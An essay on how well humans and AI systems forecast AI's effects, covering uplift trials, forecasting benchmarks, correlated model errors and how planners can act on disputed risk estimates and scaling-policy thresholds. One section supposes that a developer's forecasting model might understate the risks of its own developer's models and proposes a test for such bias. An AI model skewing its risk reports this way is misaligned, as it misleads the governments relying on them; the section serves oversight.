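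Some of the gap between speed and value may come from changes in what people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends four hours a day writing documents, at one hour per document, and four hours changing code, at five hours per change. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour.

- Before AI, the programmer produced four documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. With AI, the same work takes 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67 times.
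- With AI, the programmer produces four documents and four code changes per day. Without AI, that would have taken 24 hours, a speed-up of three times.
- The gain in value lies between the two, because the programmer wouldn't have chosen to make so many code changes when each took five hours. Under METR's formula for value, it is 2.24 times.

Two forecasters could therefore answer "1.67" and "3" while expecting the same thing. A question about how much AI will speed up work needs to specify which tasks count. This confusion can't excuse the experts' forecasts for the first trial, because the experts knew that the programmers had listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI.

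### A trial with laboratory novices

The July 2025 biology study compared AI with virologists on a test, but didn't measure whether AI helps people in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test this. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025.

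Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
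| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages match five successes among 76 people and four among 77, which are too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. If AI had raised the true success rate to 10%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes about one time in ten. But if the true rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters forecast, that would have happened less than 1% of the time.

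The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small enough that the differences could be due to chance. The virologists' main error was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, over four times the actual share. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists' knowledge of viruses may not have helped, because people who have practised a skill for years can forget how hard it is for a beginner.

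Forecasters' accuracy was again a poor predictor of their beliefs about risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median 0.18% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Experts underestimated AI on the virology test, but not in every case. In the programmer trial, 88 experts expected AI to save a lot of time, but the tools then available made people slower. Experts didn't underestimate AI's effect on the novices either.

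A lack of comparable earlier trials could explain why the errors were so large. The biology panel had no series of past results comparing AI with teams of virologists. The experts who forecast the programmer trial did have earlier studies, but these tested artificial tasks. Becker and colleagues cite two such experiments, in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fall almost exactly halfway between those results. We don't know whether they used these studies, but anyone who did would have been using results from simple, self-contained tasks to predict how AI would affect work on a million lines of familiar code.

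Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the virology test and overestimated its effect in both trials of practical help. Missing data can't explain why the errors ran in these directions. A better explanation may be that forecasting test scores is different from forecasting practical effects. A model can answer a hard question about an experiment without being able to get a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work, just as it can write correct code that a programmer then spends an hour fitting into a large project.

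AI's test performance is easily confused with "uplift", the practical help that AI gives people. The forecasts that failed in the July 2025 study were about test performance. Epoch AI, in its review of AI Digest's survey, apparently refers to this study when it says that superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated uplift. When Active Site measured uplift, it was higher in the forecasts than in the results.

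Forecasts of AI's practical effects can also be too low. AI Digest's volunteers greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The two errors are compatible because people buy tools they believe will help them. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have kept paying for it. Revenue and usage therefore need separate forecasts from productivity, even though all three are practical effects of AI.

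### A warning sign tied to a change in risk

Nobody can realistically check the biology panel's probabilities. If the true yearly risk were 1.5%, it would take about 1,600 years of observations to distinguish it from 0.3%, by the formula for comparing two forecasters. But the panel also named a measurable result, AI matching the best virologists on the test, and estimated how much it would raise the risk. A government can watch for that result and decide beforehand how to respond.

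These are conditional forecasts, like LEAP's estimates under slow and rapid progress, but it is much easier to tell how a test turned out than whether a broad scenario has occurred. People who disagree about the current risk can also agree on how much a test result would change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% might both think that a certain result would multiply it by five.

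A useful warning sign has to arrive early enough for people to act. The virology result came before the Institute had published the study, so it gave no advance notice. Organisers can reduce this risk by measuring current models first, choosing a level well above their performance and publishing the forecasts quickly.

The sign also has to be closely connected to the danger. Active Site's trial measures something closer to the danger than the virology test does, and Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how different results in a future trial would change their estimates of the risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would raise the estimated chance of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded at the tasks, the estimate would be 1.3%.

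However, trials take months, and companies may release better models before the results are ready. A test is quick enough to run on every new model. Governments could treat a high score as a first warning, then run a trial to see whether the model gives people practical help.

After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Planners shouldn't find those numbers very reassuring, because the forecasters may have stayed too close to the 2025 results. For the ten programmers who took part in both of METR's trials, the estimated effect of AI went from a slowdown to an 18% time saving within about a year. Forecasters who had seen only the first METR result could have made the same mistake.

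### Can people answer conditional questions?

The main objection to such warning signs is that people may not know how a future result would change their minds. METR's survey gives this objection some support, because two of its questions about working without AI drew noticeably different answers when the answers should have been nearly equivalent. Those workers were imagining a change to their own jobs, which should be easier than imagining how a test result would affect the chance of an epidemic.

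The July 2025 estimates are at least consistent with each other. Suppose the overall risk of 0.3% is a weighted average of the risk if AI passes the virology test by early 2026 and the risk if it doesn't. If the first risk is 1.5%, the chance of AI passing by then is at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. We would expect a low chance from people who thought AI would pass after 2030.

But once AI had passed the test, their estimate should have risen to about 1.5%. After publishing the test result, the Institute ran another survey, and the median was again 0.3%. This survey defined an outbreak more broadly, also counting $1 trillion in damage, so the estimate should if anything have been higher.

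This isn't a direct test, because the second survey included different people, some of whom may not have known about the virology result. They could also have had good reasons to give a low figure. A person who assumes that AI has reached a level they don't expect for five years may also imagine the other advances those years would bring. If AI reaches that level early, without those advances, the risk should rise by less.

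A less flattering explanation is that being asked the question leads people to change their answer. Anyone asked thirteen times how a new ability would affect the risk may feel they should raise their estimate each time. The sizes of the changes also look odd. Experts in the first study multiplied their estimate by five if AI passed a test, while forecasters in the second only roughly doubled theirs if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in a laboratory, which would be much more direct evidence of danger. I therefore trust the direction of these changes more than their size.

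The Institute can check conditional answers without waiting for an epidemic by asking the same people again after a result comes in. Three months after the first survey, it told 65 of the 77 forecasters how the novices had done and asked them again for their estimate of the risk. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, the direction one would expect after AI had helped less than forecast. If forecasters state beforehand how each possible result would change their estimate, the Institute can compare those statements with the changes they make, and give more weight to the conditional forecasts of people who change their estimates as they said they would.

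## AI systems as forecasters

Hiring human superforecasters to study a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few planners can do it often. AI systems are much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes using a system built by the company FutureSearch to forecast whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

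### From question to probability

Most of these systems use an ordinary language model, such as GPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through the research. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one design:

1. Several copies of the model research the question separately. Each searches the web, reads the results and decides what to look for next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and a forecast.
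3. A supervising model compares the forecasts, runs more searches to resolve the differences and produces one probability.
4. A statistical correction, Platt scaling, adjusts that probability.

Platt scaling raises the odds to a power *a* and multiplies them by a constant. The builders choose both numbers by checking which values would have improved earlier forecasts. With a constant of 1, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% if *a* is 1.5 and 84% if *a* is 2. The extremizing formula that Dana and colleagues used on human forecasts also turns 70% into 84%.

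Builders also put forecasting advice in the model's prompt. Metaculus tells its own bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It adds that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

AI systems' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that takes a human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

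### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict future events. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement because many are about one-off events, whereas AI is naturally good at looking up data and working out base rates.

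ForecastBench converts a Brier score B into an index, (1 − √B) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others). The Institute therefore couldn't rule out that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters, but the results don't prove that they were. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median,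 which no AI system had done before.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The Institute adjusts for the difficulty of each set of questions, but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and therefore competes with these systems, but its objections to the comparison are correct.

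### Bots against professionals on the same questions

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, avoids this problem. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions during the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

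Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots with the best results on questions that the professionals don't answer, and combines the bots' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the team's average score against the professionals in each season.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
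| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 could mean that the bots gave 49% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. A score of −0.26 means the difference is too small to notice.

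The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. It implies a standard error of about three points, so either side could really have been six points ahead. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The 95% confidence interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025 and from −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026.

Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that professionals still led by a large margin. That was out of date by 2 September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in spring, and four did so in summer.

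Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but results got worse as weaker bots joined. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project, a small group of human superforecasters beat a much larger crowd.

### What copying a price does to a score

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The copier line*, the August 2026 analysis of the benchmark, calculates the score for submitting that price unchanged. The price's average squared error is about 0.0845, and the square root of that is 0.291, so copying the price scores about 70.9 on the index.

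| Forecast | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the Institute's own models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. With it, they looked almost as good as the market, but they would have done better still by copying. A high score on market questions can therefore come almost entirely from the traders who set the price. (The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.)

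The analysis covers 423,396 resolved market forecasts. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it.

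Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters came next. According to the analysis, it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system had attracted attention by doing well on many of the same questions, so its p-value is probably too low.

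Good Judgment had already raised the possibility of copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It also complained that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. That example is fair, but a bigger weakness is that the price on half of the market questions was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little for a forecaster to add.

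A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still improve on it when the two are combined, as the football tipsters' picks did. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) notes that AIA Forecaster did worse than liquid markets on its own, but that combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone. General-purpose models seem to add less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the firm Vaticinus Research, finds that across 25 rounds of ForecastBench their contribution was close to zero and did not grow with model size. Superforecasters added far more in the one round for which the paper had human data.

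The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched but did not beat the market, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one decision in 2026.

### Trading profits

Some builders report profits that seem hard to reconcile with these results. One told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch says its system is beating the stock market by 25%.

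The Kalshi profit is probably not just luck. A trader with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money by 57,000, however they bet. Luck would be a good explanation only if tens of thousands of people had tried.

But the AI didn't need a large advantage. For example, MacKay's coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a trader stakes the recommended 20% of their money on each toss at even odds.

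1. The money grows by 20% after a win and shrinks by 20% after a loss.
2. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020.
3. Growing 57,000-fold requires total growth of ln 57,000, or about 10.95.
4. That takes about 540 bets, fewer than three a day for seven months.

Traders can also choose their markets, while ForecastBench scores a system on every question it is asked. A system that is worse than the market on 95 contracts and better on five can make money if it can tell which five to trade. So these profits don't contradict the finding that most entries do worse than the market. The founder doesn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI has already made most of the easy profits and similar systems now compete for the rest.

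The profits are good evidence of skill on questions that resolve quickly, but much weaker evidence of skill on a question about 2040, where a trader would wait 14 years for a single result.

### When information is scarce

AI systems should help most when information exists but takes a lot of work to find, like election results buried in Amharic documents. They can't look up a company's secret plans or the results of research that nobody has done yet.

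Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval publishes a separate score for questions about AI, although FutureEval includes such questions. Neither has scored forecasts made many years ahead. The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved within months, and ForecastBench's superforecaster round took place only in 2024. AI systems therefore have no measured record on questions such as when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is.

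Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, shortly before OpenAI's solution appeared.

The systems' design may contribute to such errors. Advice to favour the status quo is sensible for most subjects, but it could make a bot underestimate AI progress. Platt scaling can also cause errors, since with *a* at 1.5 it turns a 1% risk of catastrophe into 0.1%. That setting might work well on elections, but nobody has enough past cases to check whether it suits catastrophes.

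AI systems are also weak at conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at them than top superforecasters. The Institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision causes.

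Planners may also be tempted to trust these systems only when they like the forecast. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The blog's author, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. That may be right, since there are no scores on similar questions, but the same doubt would have applied to a forecast of 60%.

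### Shared errors

Two AI systems may have used the same models and read the same articles, so a planner may be wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between people's errors.

If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

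n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation (*r*) of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to nearly five.

Some of this correlation arises without faulty reasoning, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

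Choosing the most accurate models can make the problem of shared errors worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations on Metaculus questions used models that were accurate but made different mistakes. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less similar to those of the other models.

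Shared errors may also spread to markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that trading in the shares of hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's release. Traders may have begun relying on the same models for companies about which they had little other information. If so, a market price may not be an independent check on an AI forecast, because both could reflect the same model's output.

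### Leaks in tests on past events

Testing a model on future events takes months, so developers often test it on past events. But the outcomes of those events may be in its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore events after the forecast date doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify the dates of the information it learned.

Search results can also leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that a search restricted to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 still returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened that day.

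The choice of questions can also give away answers. Someone who writes test questions from 2025 news will probably not ask about the 2025 sales of a company that closed in 2024, although a forecaster in 2024 might well have faced that question. A system asked about a company's 2025 sales can therefore infer that the company probably survived.

Live tests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these leaks. So does *Prediction Arena* (2026), in which models trade real money on current markets. Testing models fairly on past AI progress is especially hard, because a model's own abilities are evidence of how fast AI improved.

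### When a developer's model forecasts its own risks

Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that very accurate forecasts might come from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. xAI and Google DeepMind already have systems near the top of ForecastBench, and forecasting start-ups usually build on large developers' models.

Suppose a government asks an AI system how likely its developer's next model is to cause a disaster. The developer would benefit from a low estimate. It also controls how the system is trained, and if it runs the forecasts itself, it can choose which ones to publish. Even without deliberate interference, the system could learn the developer's optimism from company documents.

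Researchers could look for such a bias in forecasts of safety incidents, although nobody can detect it by scoring forecasts of catastrophe. They could ask OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about incidents at both companies. If each model gave its own developer a lower chance of an incident than the other model did, that would be a warning sign, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for any incidents to happen.

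Using a rival's model only partly solves the problem, because developers may share an interest in avoiding regulation and their models often make the same mistakes. A government could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, write the prompts itself and publish every forecast. That would stop a developer from hiding unwelcome answers, but it wouldn't remove any bias the model learned in training.

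## Using disputed forecasts in decisions about AI

Governments and AI companies have to decide on precautions long before anyone can tell whose forecasts were right. They can often do so without resolving the disagreement between forecasters, because people who disagree about a risk may still agree on what to do about it.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs c and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a disaster. If the disaster has a probability of p and would cause a loss of L, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth taking if that is more than it costs, which means that

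p > c / (rL)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above $1 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion), or 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. If they had given those figures for this disaster, a planner who trusted the experts would take the precaution and one who trusted the superforecasters would not.

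| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Worth taking at 0.38%? | Worth taking at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $5 billion | 5% | No | No |

In this example, a planner needs to know which group is right only when considering a precaution that costs between $380 million and $3 billion.

The fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, r, matters as much as the probability. If the $1 billion precaution removed only 2% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 5%, and neither group's forecast would be high enough to justify the precaution. It is also easier to learn about r, because a company can test this month whether a safeguard stops people from misusing a model, but nobody can test whether a forecast of 3% is correct.

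For human extinction, the loss is far larger than $1 trillion. If a government counted only 340 million Americans and valued each life at $10 million, near the figure that American agencies use to assess safety rules, the loss would be $3,400 trillion. Removing a tenth of the risk would then be worth about $1.3 trillion, even if the probability of extinction were only 0.38%. On these figures, both groups should support almost any affordable measure that works. The main dispute is whether a measure would work or would make things worse, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. But the same arithmetic would justify spending $340 million to remove a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk that somebody had made up, so a planner who multiplies by such a large loss first needs some reason to believe the probability.

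### Two ways to average 0.38% and 3%

A planner who doesn't want to choose between the groups can average their forecasts. The arithmetic mean is 1.69%, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.07%. Both are above the 1% threshold. But if the precaution cost $1.4 billion, only a planner using the arithmetic mean would take it.

The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who thinks one group has the right probability and each group is equally likely to be right. Its weakness is that the larger estimate dominates. If the superforecasters found strong new evidence and cut their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0038%, the mean would fall only to 1.5%.

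The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups have made rough estimates of the same quantity, and that each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. A hundredfold cut in the superforecasters' estimate would lower this average tenfold, to 0.11%. However, a single forecast of zero makes the whole average zero.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean matters most when one person disagrees with all the others. If nine panellists say 0.1% and the tenth says 30%, the arithmetic mean is 3.1% and the geometric mean is 0.18%. A planner should read the tenth panellist's explanation before choosing a formula. The arithmetic mean is the better guide to expected losses if the explanation might well be right, but the geometric mean is less distorted by the mistake if the panellist misread the question.

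It can also help to start from the decision and work out how much weight the experts would need to change it. The combined forecast passes 1% once the experts get 24% of the weight with the arithmetic mean, or 47% with the geometric mean. Two officials who would give the experts 40% and 80% of the weight don't need to settle their disagreement if they use the arithmetic mean, because both would take the precaution.

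### Following the best record

One policy is to act on whichever combined forecast has scored best in the past. Leech and Yagudin give an argument for this in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Anyone can check a forecaster's scores, but governments usually choose experts by qualifications and job titles, which are a poor guide to accuracy. Even if the best expert on a subject would beat most forecasters, a government that can't identify that expert may be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. Choosing a source in advance also makes it harder for officials to pick a forecast because they like its conclusion.

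The main objection is that these forecasting records come from questions that resolve quickly. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about extinction. Forecasters with good public records may also lack private information. From early December 2021, American intelligence described the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine as "notable" and later as "very high". According to IFP, Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On 14 February, ten days before the invasion, the American government moved its embassy's work from Kyiv to Lviv. The move was a small disruption compared with leaving diplomats in a city under attack, so it would have made sense even if the probability of an invasion had been well below 50%.

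Outsiders have a similar disadvantage on AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had openly warned of this. Outsiders had some reason to discount such self-interested warnings, but in this case the insiders were closer to METR's figure.

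### Following the best explanation

A planner could instead give most weight to the people who best understand how an outcome would come about. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows what this can add. She took METR's estimate and worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher at Anthropic:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better methods. If growth in computing hasn't sped up, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. They would have to arrive three times as fast if the two had contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if methods had contributed twice as much. The size of the acceleration is itself uncertain, so Cotra uses a range of two to three.
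2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of the figure in step 1, which is four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times.

A planner can use Cotra's reasoning to work out which facts to check, which a survey median would not show. Her reasoning could also reveal a turning point that trend extrapolation would miss. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simply continuing it leads to superintelligence within a year.

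But the answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has scored. Step 2 raises the figure from step 1 to the power 1/a, where a is the importance of researchers' work relative to the total. Cotra sets a at 0.5. At 0.7 the answer is about three to five times, and at 0.3 it is 10 to 39 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the programmers in METR's first trial badly overestimated how much AI helped them.

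Planners also have to decide whose explanation is best before they know the outcome. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete was about to level off. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, reports that on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the faster trend. The researchers' theory was reasonable, since growth usually does level off, but anyone who planned around it would have been unprepared for the next models.

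### Measures that need less agreement

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not base policy on these probabilities at all. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the size of the risk. He has an interest in believing that careful developers can make AI safe, but the point is sound. A forecast of 3% already includes a guess about what governments will do, so governments can't use it to decide whether to act.

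Planners can also try to limit the harm from a disaster, whatever its probability. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a conference in June 2026 that success in disaster management can mean 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

Some measures are worth taking under every forecast that a planner considers credible. In the earlier example, these measures cost less than $380 million. More expensive measures can qualify if they have other benefits. Suppose the $1 billion precaution is better computer security, which would also prevent $700 million of ordinary theft. The reduction in disaster risk then has to justify only the remaining $300 million. The threshold falls from 1% to 0.3%, so both groups should support the precaution.

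This approach still depends on probabilities, because someone has to decide which forecasts to take seriously. It can also leave a planner with measures that are too weak. If the only safeguard that works costs $2 billion, a planner who insists on agreement will reject it, even though anyone who believes the experts' 3% forecast would expect it to prevent $3 billion in losses.

### Waiting for a warning sign

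Lawmakers and others can agree to act if AI reaches a measurable level of ability, such as the virologists' score on the biology test, without first choosing between forecasts of 0.38% and 3%. Anthropic (2026) describes this as the principle behind its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in 2023. If a model passed a certain level, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

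The biggest danger is that the warning comes too late. Suppose a government needs three months to confirm that AI has reached the warning level and another 12 months to put safeguards in place. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as it has since 2024, it will grow about 13-fold in those 15 months. The government should therefore set the warning level at no more than a thirteenth of the level it considers dangerous. But if AI then starts to improve twice as fast, it will reach the dangerous level after seven and a half months, only four and a half months into the 12 needed for safeguards. Governments can save time after the warning by doing slow work, such as passing the necessary laws, beforehand.

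Warning signs can also be hard to read. Anthropic found its levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but says its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

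A company can also change its own rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and by July it had issued four more versions of the policy.

### Anthropic acts on a forecast

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic clarified in an earlier revision that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI's abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. On Cotra's figures, doubling the rate of progress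 takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work.

Over about three months in 2026, Anthropic and METR gave several different accounts of how close the company was.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI has sped up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| August | Private version of the report | Probably just under two, but plausibly over |
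| 2 November | Prospectus for Anthropic's share sale | It may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | This model probably doesn't meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects |

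*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the August report, which METR was able to read. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

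Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expected progress, because test results arrive only after researchers have done the work that produced them. The company admitted in its 2 November prospectus that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. METR's assessment, based on an 11-week investigation and interviews with about 15 employees, gives the decision some support. But Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, went further than Anthropic and concluded that observed progress had already crossed the threshold.

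With so much uncertainty, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2. It would be more useful for Anthropic to decide in advance how sure it needs to be. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of missing a real acceleration and q is the probability that the acceleration is real, the company should declare the threshold met when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, or

q > F / (F + M)

If missing an acceleration would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should act once the probability of an acceleration passes 1/11, or about 9%.

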